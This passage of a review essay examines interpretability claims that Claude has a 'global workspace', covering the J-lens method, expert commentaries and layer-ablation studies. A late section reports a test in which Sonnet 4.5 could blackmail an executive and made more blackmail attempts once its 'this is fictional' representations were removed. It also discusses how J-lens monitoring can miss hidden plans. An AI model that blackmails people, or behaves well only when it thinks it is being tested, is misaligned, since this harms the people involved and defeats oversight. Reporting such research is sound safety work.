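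A later experiment supports this. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers, and when the researchers swapped them for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". Anthropic invited three commentaries on the paper, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports that his team got similar multilingual results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight Chinese model. He warns that English words might come first in such readouts simply because their vectors are longer and so produce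 larger scores.

The comparison with the brain's hub is loose. In a text-only model, Chinese and English enter through the same embedding table and share the same residual stream, so there are no separate spokes to join. The comparison fits better when a model first runs pictures through a separate image encoder. There is also some evidence of integration in the stricter sense of synergy, which is information that parts of a network carry only jointly. Urbina-Rodríguez and others, cited in the Anthropic paper, measured synergy and found a "synergistic core" in the middle layers, with more redundant layers on either side.

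A hub brings information together. A global workspace must also select some of it and send it out again, so that name promises more.

### The global workspace in the brain

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, which ties the theory to particular cells and events in the brain.

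In this theory, vision, language and the control of movement each have fast, specialized circuits that work in parallel and largely in isolation. When a word flashes on a screen, the visual circuits process it whether or not the viewer notices it, and it competes with everything else the brain is processing. The activity soon dies away if the word loses this competition. If it wins, then after about 250 milliseconds the activity suddenly amplifies itself and settles into a sustained state across the prefrontal cortex and many other areas. Dehaene and Naccache call this ignition. Cells with long axons broadcast the word to the other specialized circuits, and loops between areas keep it active, so the viewer can name it, remember it or press a button in response.

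Ignition is all or nothing. A flash at the threshold produces a strong response on some trials and a weak one on others, with few in between. The workspace also has a very small capacity. People counting basketball passes can miss a person in a gorilla suit, and people making two quick decisions are often hundreds of milliseconds slower on the second.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who work on AI consciousness and welfare, list four conditions for a global workspace in another of the invited commentaries. A system needs specialized modules that work in parallel, a limited-capacity bottleneck, broadcast from the workspace to all the modules, and a selection process for new contents that depends on what the workspace already contains. They add that this picture is contested and probably idealized even for humans.

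The theory is about access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report. Anthropic's researchers take no position on the separate question of whether having that information feels like anything.

### The argument for a workspace in Claude

Anthropic's case comes down to seven premises:

1. Some directions in the residual stream dispose the model to say particular words.
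2. The model also uses these directions in reasoning whose answer is a different word.
3. They carry this kind of content only in a middle band of layers.
4. Few of them are active at a time, and the model commits to one reading of an unclear input near the start of the band.
5. Later parts of the network respond to them more strongly and widely than to other directions.
6. A lot of routine processing goes on without them.
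7. A structure with these properties deserves the name "global workspace", even if it is built differently from the brain's.

Experiments can support or undermine the first six. The seventh is a decision about how to use a term.

### How the J-lens works

The J-lens (Jacobian lens) finds the directions in the first premise by measuring how a small change in the middle of the network affects the output.

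Take the stream vector h at layer ℓ and position t, and add a small vector δ to it. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. If δ is small enough, the effect at position t′ is close to proportional:

change in h_final at t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a square table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final stream changes with entry j of the earlier one.

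A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things. In a question about legs, the direction for "spider" may mostly raise the score of "8", while its more general tendency is to make the model say "spider" sooner or later. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers average over all starting positions t, all positions t′ from t onward and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

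This gives one matrix per layer. They then use it in place of all the layers after ℓ and apply the model's usual last steps, with W as the unembedding:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each row of the matrix W J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token. Apart from normalization, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with h.

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. The structure of a transformer explains why this works near the end of a network. Each layer adds something to the stream, so its own Jacobian at a single position has the form I + F, where I is the identity and F comes from what the layer adds. Leaving aside the effects that travel through other positions, the chain rule multiplies these together:

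(I + F_L) · … · (I + F_ℓ+2) · (I + F_ℓ+1)

The product may be close to I for layers near the output, where only a few factors remain, but it can be very different from I for early layers, where there are dozens.

A stream with two entries shows what goes wrong. Suppose the unembedding reads the score for "spider" from the first entry and the score for "the" from the second. At layer 40 the model stores "spider" in the second entry, and later layers move it to the first:

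h = (0, 2), J = [0.2, 1.5; 0, 0.3], J h = (3, 0.6)

The logit lens reads h directly and ranks "the" first. The J-lens applies J and ranks "spider" first.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has entries, so the J-lens vectors together can produce practically any activation. The J-space is therefore defined more narrowly, as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in that set, and the remainder is the difference between the two.

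They also use the vectors to edit activations. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how much of each vector the stream contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the stream unchanged.

### From saying a word to using it

The most basic objection is that the method finds reportable content because that is all it measures. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, a post on The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the J-lens is a mathematical measure of reportability. If a theory equates consciousness with what a system can report, and researchers track consciousness with a measure derived from reports, the test can never contradict the theory. Hoel considers such a theory unfalsifiable and trivial. He also notes that the simpler logit lens recovers much of the same structure, as Anthropic's team acknowledges.

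The objection applies strongly to the experiments on verbal report. In one, the model silently picks a sport, and the J-lens shows "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swap "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model says "Rugby". A method that selects directions for their effect on words should pass this test, and the researchers say they expected some such relationship by construction.

It is weaker against the experiments on reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens at middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps put the expected new answer first in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

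To test whether the vector for "spider" works only because it contains a component of the answer, "8", the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate word with swaps of the answer. If it did, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by about 17 percent in the median case.

Another test started from vectors computed without the J-lens. For each intermediate word, the researchers averaged the activations from prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They split each vector into its J-space component, which typically had 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering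 the J-space at later layers.

The reasoning could have run through the remainder, which holds most of the information. Hoel asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning. It could if a model used one set of directions to choose words and another for intermediate steps. On these questions, Claude mostly uses the same directions for both. This result about the network can be tested without accepting the theory of consciousness.

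### Where the workspace begins and ends

The researchers divided Sonnet 4.5 into regions using 25 evenly spaced layers, renumbered from 0 to 100 by percentage depth. The names "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" are based on five measurements.

The main one compares layers by the geometry of their J-lens vectors. For each layer, one makes a table K of the similarities between every pair of vectors and centers it. The similarity of layers a and b, called centered kernel alignment (CKA), is then

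CKA(a, b) = tr(K_a K_b) / √(tr(K_a²) · tr(K_b²))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The value is high when the same words are neighbours in both layers, even if the vectors themselves have rotated. In Sonnet 4.5, the comparison of all layers with one another gives three blocks, a long one in the middle and shorter ones at the ends.

The other measurements are how often the top J-lens tokens include the model's actual next token, how peaked the token scores are, how long a token stays on top as the text goes on, and how many dimensions the vectors spread over. Excess kurtosis, the measure of peakedness, is zero for a bell curve and high when a few tokens score far above the rest.

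| Measurement | First third | Middle | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between layers | One block | One long block | One small block |
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Same top word at nearby positions | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls back toward chance |
| Dimensions in use | Few | Many | Somewhat more |

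The changes occur at about layers 38 and 92. Between these layers, the lens shows words that persist over several tokens and differ from the next word of the text.

Some of the pattern follows from the arithmetic. The Jacobians of two neighbouring layers on the same prompt share all their factors except one, so neighbouring layers should resemble each other more than distant ones do. This alone would make the similarity fade gradually with distance. The evidence for distinct regions comes from the sharp edges, but the researchers write that sampling only some of the layers exaggerates the sharpness. They add that in some models the transition is more gradual or the blocks contain smaller ones.

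All five measurements depend on the J-lens, which makes the lower boundary uncertain. The first third of the network may contain nothing the model could put into words, or it may contain such content in a form the lens can't read, since an average over everything between layer 10 and the output is a crude summary. The researchers say they can't tell which, so a "sensory" layer in their scheme is primarily a layer where the J-lens detects little.

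Above layer 92, the workspace's upper boundary, J-lens vectors still exist and are more strongly connected to the output than anywhere else. The researchers exclude these layers from the workspace because the content is mostly the next token. They call this judgment "somewhat post-hoc" and say they have no principled definition that separates a workspace representation from a motor one. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers too. Hoel considers the exclusion the paper's weakest point, because without it the workspace would just be whatever is reportable. Fixing a definition in advance and then applying it to a new model would answer his objection.

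### Ambiguous words and ignition

One experiment on the lower boundary does not depend on the J-lens. The researchers took 16 pairs of country names and 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In place of a country's embedding, they inserted a mixture of two:

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes smoothly from country B to country A. At every layer, they measured how far the activation had moved along the line between the two pure cases, which amounts to

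share = (h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

The share is 0 for a pure B and 1 for a pure A. In the early layers, it changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold. Even for the most ambiguous mixtures, the middle and late layers usually favored one country on any given prompt, especially within the J-space.

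This analysis is the closest thing in the paper to ignition. The team added it after Dehaene and Naccache complained in their first draft that the paper had not shown a sudden, competitive entry into the workspace. In their final text, Dehaene and Naccache accept that the later layers settle quickly on one reading, but they keep the heading "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated." They suggest showing a multimodal model an image at increasing contrast and looking for a threshold in the J-space while earlier layers respond gradually.

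On Hoel's plainer reading, a model given an ambiguous prompt commits to an interpretation. The Anthropic paper also cites Janiak and others, who had already found stable regions with sharp boundaries in the middle layers when they moved gradually from one input to another. A sharp threshold is therefore good evidence of a decision, and its position near layer 38 gives some independent support for placing the layer boundary there. But ignition in the brain involves feedback as well as a threshold. The activity amplifies the circuits that first detected the stimulus, whereas nothing at layer 38 can change what layer 10 has already computed at the same position.

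### How much fits

To estimate capacity, the researchers rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until another vector helped no more than a random direction would. They needed a median of about 25 vectors in the workspace layers and almost none in the first third of the layers. The J-space component never explained more than 10 percent of the variance beyond what random directions did.

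Many of the twenty-five vectors stand for related words, so the count isn't directly comparable to the three or four items that people can keep in working memory. After the model read "shark" at the start of a list, its J-lens readout also contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". A second experiment used lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words read so far across all the workspace layers, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, the readout contained nearly the whole list within a few items, including words the model had not yet read. After a change of category, the old words disappeared from the readout within a few tokens.

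The researchers conclude that the J-space represents a theme more than a list of separate items. Dehaene and Naccache agree, and suggest that it may be closer to a single state of mind. Butlin and colleagues are less sure that the numbers measure capacity, because a concept without a one-token name could be active and not be counted.

Even if the limit is real, it need not be a bottleneck. In global workspace theory, processors depend on the workspace to exchange information. In a transformer, later layers can read the whole residual stream, including the 90 percent or more that lies outside the J-space, and attention can fetch activations from earlier positions, so a word that no longer appears in the J-lens readout may still be available. The Anthropic researchers cite this access to earlier text as a difference from human working memory.

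### Broadcast

To test broadcast directly, the researchers made the same edit in several questions. They swapped the J-lens vector for France with the one for China, and the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same edit should not have changed all three answers.

The swap was less reliable across a wider set of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words. It put the expected answer first in 76 trials, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were more common when the original word appeared only weakly in the J-lens. Claude may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the J-space in a direction that the lens misses.

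The researchers also looked for broadcast in the weights. They fed a direction v into the next MLP and compared the size of the output with that for random directions u:

gain(v) = |MLP(v)| / median of |MLP(u)|

The gain for J-lens vectors was near 1 before the workspace, rose to about 10 within it and fell again at the end, while the gain for the directions that individual neurons write stayed near 1 throughout. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the difference in connections is about a hundredfold in some parts of the network.

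These figures are less impressive than they look, because the J-lens picks out directions that have a large effect on the output, and a direction can have such an effect only if later layers respond to it. Butlin and colleagues make this point too. As a control for the attention heads, the researchers compared the J-lens vectors with rotated copies that have the same geometry. But rotation destroys the relation to the weights that the J-lens selects for, so the control doesn't remove this concern.

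Ablation gives better evidence that some attention heads carry J-space content from one position to another. The researchers switched off the 1 percent of heads in the workspace layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and accurately. At the most affected layers, 67 percent of the top 25 J-lens tokens remained in place, compared with 86 percent when the researchers switched off random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. In another test, the researchers added a word's J-lens vector while the model read the question, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. Switching off the selected heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 percent, while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

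"Broadcast" still means something weaker here than in the brain. Every later layer can read every direction in the residual stream, so the J-space can differ from the rest of the stream only in how strongly and how widely the network responds to it.

### What fails without the J-space

For the broadest ablation, the team removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position from the stream, over a band of layers. They kept the vector for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning and not just its choice of output. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks.

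Even the heaviest ablation hardly affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. But accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Performance also fell well below that of the smaller, unablated Haiku 4.5 on decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, answering trivia questions, translating and writing sonnets. The ablated model did much better at school mathematics when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, perhaps because it could refer back to the intermediate results it had written.

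The researchers describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. But most of the tasks the model could still do require only a choice or a copied phrase, while most of those it failed require an answer in its own words. These tasks alone therefore can't be used to distinguish flexible reasoning from open-ended writing.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers showed the model passages in a language that the text never named and replaced, for example, "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French." When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, a task as open-ended as any in the battery, it wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

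In a related test on text with lines of a fixed width, the model had to keep track of the number of characters to break its own lines in the right place. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the width of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

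So the same fact can affect the output with or without the J-space, depending on the task. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet predict, for an arbitrary task, whether the model will use the J-space. Anthropic's summary for general readers lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't need it, yet ablating the J-space sharply lowered scores on trivia questions. The researchers suggest that one could define "automatic" as whatever survives the ablation, but then the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would be true by definition.

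### Missing modules, loops and cells

Even if the first six premises hold, several parts of the original theory have no counterpart in Claude. The researchers found no clearly separate processors for a workspace to connect. Butlin and colleagues explain that this also complicates the idea of global broadcast. In the brain theory, "global" means that the information reaches all the modules, but in a network of many overlapping circuits, only some of which use the J-space, it is unclear what "all" would refer to.

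A larger gap is the absence of loops, which in the brain let activity circulate and keep a thought going with no new input. The Anthropic team replies that depth can partly substitute for repeated processing over time, because a feedforward network can imitate a recurrent one for as many steps as it has layers. For longer stretches, a model writes tokens and reads them back. Dehaene and Naccache make the same two points but still call the lack of recurrence a key difference.

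The reply is fair about serial steps. Claude's J-space contains 21, then 42 and then 49 at successive depths as it works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. But depth does not send information back to the early processors. Information returns to them only through the tokens the model produces, which are a very narrow channel compared with the brain's loops.

The next difference Dehaene and Naccache describe is a problem for the phrase "workspace layers". Their theory predicts particular workspace cells with long axons, which are densest in the prefrontal cortex and other association areas. The J-space is instead a set of directions across ordinary units that also carry all the other information. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a detail of implementation that has little bearing on whether a machine could be conscious, and they note that, based on recordings from monkeys, the brain may use overlapping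 codes too.

The evidence is about the J-space, which accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the middle layers. By the paper's own account, everything else in those layers, including the character counts and much of the grammar, is outside the workspace. If the researchers are right, a workspace operates in any layer between 38 and 92, but calling such a layer a "workspace layer", as one calls a patch of tissue "motor cortex", suggests that the workspace is its main function.

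Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the name "global workspace" combines. The weakest is that the model has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and use flexibly. A stronger claim is that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream has the modules and broadcast described in global workspace theory. They find strong support for the privileged set but only suggestive evidence for the stream, because nobody yet knows how information gets into the J-space. They don't object to the name, but they think it implies more than the experiments have established.

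### Other models

Nanda's team repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B before publication, using a J-lens they computed from 25 prompts. The similarity comparison gave notably less clean blocks than Claude's. There appeared to Nanda to be four or five bands in total, with two or three overlapping ones where Claude has a single workspace.

| Experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
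| Keeping a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Intermediate words in multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Typing errors | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planned rhymes in poetry | Failed |
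| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The result on factual questions is the most awkward, because the evidence for intermediate steps in Claude depends on the intermediate swap taking effect earlier. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. If the vector for Paris is roughly the vector for France plus a direction for "capital city", a model can reach "Paris" without first computing "France". He attributes the failures in poetry and arithmetic to possible experimental errors or a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has supporting evidence yet. The arithmetic result in Claude was also among those that had persuaded him most.

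Nanda's team also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's J-lens on puns, lines of poetry and other text of uncertain type. Subtracting the tokens' vectors made the model less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls these results preliminary and says it is hard to rule out that such an intervention simply damages the model.

Hoel also cites an analysis by someone at the company Prime Intellect, who applied Anthropic's published code to a range of open models and found no sharp three-part structure in them. Writing in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel says he doesn't want to rely on it too heavily, since it isn't an exact replication and Anthropic has not released enough detail for one. He argues that if models that could pass for Claude in many conversations lack the three blocks, this undermines any prediction that Claude is conscious because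 it has a global workspace.

Even in Claude, the middle band may not be uniform. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment that the Anthropic team ran at their suggestion. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was told to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed the vector for "France" in the early workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked to, but it also named France about five times as often when told to name a different country. Removing the vector in the late workspace layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. If the early and late parts of the workspace have different functions, the extra bands in Qwen are less surprising, and "workspace" is a coarse label for both models.

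### The finding and the name

Nanda separates the claim that models have shared intermediate variables from the comparison with a global workspace. He calls the evidence overwhelming that models store intermediate results in consistent directions that many circuits can use. He had expected something like this, because a model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" before it is clear whether sport will be relevant, and it is efficient to store the result in a form that any later circuit can use. He expresses no strong opinion on whether this is a global workspace, and he finds the workspace claim the least interesting in the paper.

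This separation also helps explain the replications. Messy bands in open models count against a general division into sensory, workspace and motor regions. They have little bearing on shared variables, which don't require sharp boundaries, and Nanda found evidence of such variables in a model whose bands were messy. "Shared intermediate variables" is a less vivid term than "global workspace", but it covers the best-supported results without implying modules, loops or ignition.

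The choice of name has practical consequences for auditors, who examine models for hidden or harmful reasoning. They have good reason to use the J-lens. In a test scenario that gives Sonnet 4.5 the opportunity to blackmail an executive, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed a set of vectors for such words, blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Nanda thinks part of this effect may come from stopping the model from writing words like "test" in its reasoning, which would then affect what it does next.

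A clean J-lens readout does not show that a model has no plan. An auditor could draw that conclusion by taking the name "workspace" literally and assuming that everything outside it is automatic and of no interest, like the brain's control of posture. The character count guided the line breaks without appearing in the J-lens, and a harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might operate in the same way. The lens can also miss a concept that has no one-token name, or show only part of it, as when it shows "black" for "blackmail". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives these same reasons for not treating the J-lens as sufficient for monitoring. Nanda expects the lens to suggest hypotheses, with many false alarms and some misses, and would want other methods used to check those hypotheses.

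## Stage: whether layers perceive, then think, then act

Together, "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" name three kinds of layer and imply an order in which the network takes in the text, works on it and then produces a word. Part of this is true by construction, because layers run in a fixed order. But the idea that the work happens in stages, each finishing before the next begins, needs evidence.

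Write P, T and A for perceiving, thinking and acting. The strict version of the claim is

output = A(T(P(input)))

with two conditions. T needs P's finished result and can do little with a partial one, and no layer in T or A goes back to P's kind of work. Anthropic's workspace paper does not argue for anything this strict.

### What the sequence predicts

The rival view is gradual refinement, in which every layer reads the residual stream and adds a small correction, and neighbouring layers do similar work. The two views predict different results when researchers delete, swap or repeat layers.

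Suppose neighbouring layers a and b add the updates f_a and f_b to the stream h. In the normal order, b receives a stream that already contains a's update. This changes b's own update by about J_b f_a, where J_b is the Jacobian of f_b. So, approximately:

normal order: h + f_a + f_b + J_b f_a

a and b swapped: h + f_a + f_b + J_a f_b

a deleted: h + f_b

Swapping the two layers therefore causes an error of J_a f_b − J_b f_a, and deleting layer a causes an error of f_a + J_b f_a. If each update is a tenth as long as the stream, and a layer's update shifts by a tenth of any change in its input, then deletion causes an error of about 0.1 of the stream's length, and swapping causes one of at most about 0.02. So if the refinement picture is right, swapping two neighbouring layers should do much less harm than deleting one of them.

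This no longer holds if b is the first layer of a new stage and depends on a's result. J_b is then large, because b's update changes a lot when a's contribution is missing, and swapping the two layers makes b run before a has added that contribution.

| Intervention | Strict stages | Gradual refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one layer | Severe if later layers depend on its result | Mild if its update is small |
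| Swap two neighbours | Severe across a boundary between stages | Milder than deletion |
| Repeat a block of layers | No gain, because the stage has already finished | A small gain, or some overshoot |

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues studied five model families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed one layer at a time, or swapped two adjacent layers, without retraining. Their main results from these tests come from eight models, four GPT-2 and four Pythia. The models typically kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions.

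Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. Swapping the first two layers, or deleting the first, ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last two was about as bad in some models, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, as expected under the refinement account.

From this pattern and other measurements, the team proposed four stages:

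1. Detokenization joins tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering builds up information about meaning and context.
3. Prediction ensembling turns that information into candidates for the next token.
4. Residual sharpening suppresses the weaker candidates.

The best evidence that the second stage comes before the third is a comparison of two measurements. Probes for whether "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences were most accurate in the middle layers. The logit lens showed no confident next-token prediction until about the midpoint, after which uncertainty fell steadily. So the models carried usable information about meaning before they had narrowed down the next word.

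That supports an order of stages, but not a sharp switch from one to the next. If the stages were strictly separate, damage should jump around the midpoint, where the second stage is supposed to give way to the third, but the models were robust there. Lad's team also describes the boundaries as approximate, says several stages can take place within one layer, and notes that individual tokens may follow different paths.

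The harm from deleting the first or last layers is also weaker evidence for stages than it seems. These layers change the residual stream much more than the others do, and deleting a large update should do more harm than deleting a small one whether or not the layers form stages.

### Changing the order of the middle layers

One swap changes very little, so rearranging most of the network is a harder test. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compared the middle layers to painters on an assembly line who each add a few strokes to the same canvas. They worked mainly with Llama 2 models and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. They left the outer layers in place and changed how the middle ones ran. They tested Llama 2 on science questions, common sense, word problems and word prediction. The table orders the variants from most to least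 harmful, by average or median score.

| What happened to the middle layers | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| All replaced by copies of the centre layer | Fell quickly to the level of guessing |
| Skipped | Declined gradually |
| Run side by side on the same input, with outputs averaged | Better than skipping, but very poor on math word problems |
| Run in reverse order | Better than running side by side |
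| Run in random order | Better than reversed |
| Run side by side, with the average fed back in, three passes in all | Best of the variants |

Llama 2 did better with its middle layers reversed than without them. If those layers carried out a strict sequence of steps, reversing them should have been disastrous, since the final step of thinking would come first. The middle layers can evidently use a residual stream that other layers have left in an unfamiliar state.

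But copies of the centre layer were not an adequate replacement for the middle layers, so the middle layers do not all do the same thing. Sun and colleagues conclude that these layers share a way of representing information but perform different functions on it.

They also suggest that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input, which would explain why feeding the average back in helps. There is a simpler possibility. Averaging M layers gives

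h + (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M) / M

so every layer's update shrinks by a factor of M, and running the group again restores some of the lost size. This would also account for their finding that the best number of passes rises roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the group.

Nearly all the changes reduced performance most on math word problems and abstract reasoning. This is evidence that some computation happens in sequence, since the second step of a calculation needs the result of the first. It also fits the intermediate results that appeared in order in Claude's middle layers. But these arithmetic steps occur within the middle of the network and don't divide the whole network into perceiving, thinking and acting.

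### Repeating layers

Experiments that repeat layers seem at first to show that the middle layers are special. In *rys ii*, the second of the "LLM Neuroanatomy" blog posts, David Noel Ng (2026) ran each possible block of layers in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B twice, without retraining, and measured the change in score on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 questions about people's emotions in social situations. Repeating blocks in the middle raised both scores, and repeating blocks near the ends lowered them. The best block, layers 24 to 34, added 0.12 to the arithmetic score and 0.09 to the emotion score.

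Ng explains this with three phases: encoding in layers 0 to 5, reasoning in roughly layers 10 to 50, and decoding from about layer 55. In the reasoning phase, the model represented a fact in English more like the same fact in Chinese than like an English poem. If these layers share a common format, an earlier layer can take a later layer's output as input, so the model can run the block again. The explanation is sensible, but the comparison used only four texts, a fact and a poem in each language.

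Ng also makes a stronger claim, that the middle contains "circuits", groups of layers that work only as a whole. The first post reported that repeating a single layer almost never helped. In the second, Ng remeasured 397 promising arrangements on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social scenarios, and four offered the best trade between size and performance:

| Layers repeated | Arithmetic gain | Emotion gain |
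|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31–33 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30–34 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

Repeating layer 33 alone gave about 94 percent of the emotion gain from repeating eight layers. Ng interprets this as a sign of a small core circuit, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layers must run together. Repeating a single layer would have the same effect if that layer made a useful correction that was slightly too small.

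The small question sets are another problem. Ng's sweep of single-layer repeats used 16 scenarios, and no repeat raised the emotion score by more than 0.013. On the larger set, repeating layer 33 raised it by 0.095. The search results therefore depend heavily on the questions, and the sharp edges in Ng's maps of the network may also depend on them.

Other researchers found gains outside the middle. When Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice, repeats in the later half of the model made predictions more confident, and those at 80 to 90 percent of the depth also improved benchmark scores. *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) duplicated only the self-attention parts of layers and found that repeating the initial ones once or twice often gave a significant boost. These results count against a general rule that only repeating "thinking" layers helps. They don't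 refute Ng's result for Qwen, because the studies used different models, duplicated different parts and measured different things.

### Relations that peak twice

Interventions can show whether the network still works when its layers are reordered, but not what kind of information the layers handle. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) examines that information with probes fitted to every layer of two Llama models. Some probes predicted a property of one object, such as whether an apple is edible. Others predicted a relation between objects, such as whether people consider "church" and "organ" related, or whether an analogy between four objects was valid.

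In the small, 28-layer model, the results were close to the textbook hierarchy. Information about single objects was clearest in layers 2 to 7, about relations in layers 8 to 12, and about analogies in layers 10 to 15. But even here the last two ranges overlap, which makes it doubtful that each stage ends before the next begins.

In the 80-layer model, probe performance on relations and analogies peaked twice, around layers 12 to 16 and again around layers 25 to 33. The pattern was clearest in what the attention and MLP blocks added to the residual stream, which suggests that the network adds information about these relations in two separate ranges of layers instead of just carrying earlier information forward. The same double peak appears in Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model.

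Bogdan also put about 100 words of filler after the target phrase and read the activations at the last word. Information about the phrase then appeared in deeper layers than without the filler. In the large model, it rose during the dip between the two peaks and was strongest near the second. The model might therefore process a phrase locally, bring in the wider context and then return to the phrase, or it might run two hierarchies in parallel, one for phrases and one for whole documents. Neither explanation fits a single pass from simple to abstract, and both are still guesses because the evidence comes only from probes.

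Some of the order across layers is consistent between models. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) tested 58 properties of words in ten models. Probe scores for properties such as how common a word is tended to peak in earlier layers than scores for its emotional tone or concreteness. To check that the probes weren't just fitting noise, the researchers shuffled each property's values among the words, fitted a probe to the shuffled values, and subtracted its score from the original probe's score.

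The peaks, however, were low. When the researchers averaged a word's activations over 50 natural sentences, or put it in a fixed sentence, probes kept 80 to 90 percent of their best score over large parts of the network. Word frequency may come "before" emotional tone in average position, even though most layers contain a good deal of information about both.

### Small updates in the middle

The strongest case for refinement comes from measuring how much each layer changes the residual stream. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the stream before and after each layer of Pythia-410m. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by similar, much smaller angles of about 26 degrees (0.45 radians). This pattern held for 99.6 percent of tokens, and most of the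 exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents.

They then compared models of different depths. The middle layers of deeper Pythia models made smaller turns, with the average angle roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, while the large turns at the two ends hardly changed. If depth added new stages, a deeper model should instead keep the early steps of a shallow one and add new kinds of work after them.

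"Refinement" could still mean two things. The layers might follow a smooth path, so that more layers mean smaller steps along the same curve. Or they might work like an ensemble, in which each makes a rough estimate of the needed correction and their errors partly cancel. If ℓ layers have independent errors with variance σ², the variance of the average is

σ² / ℓ

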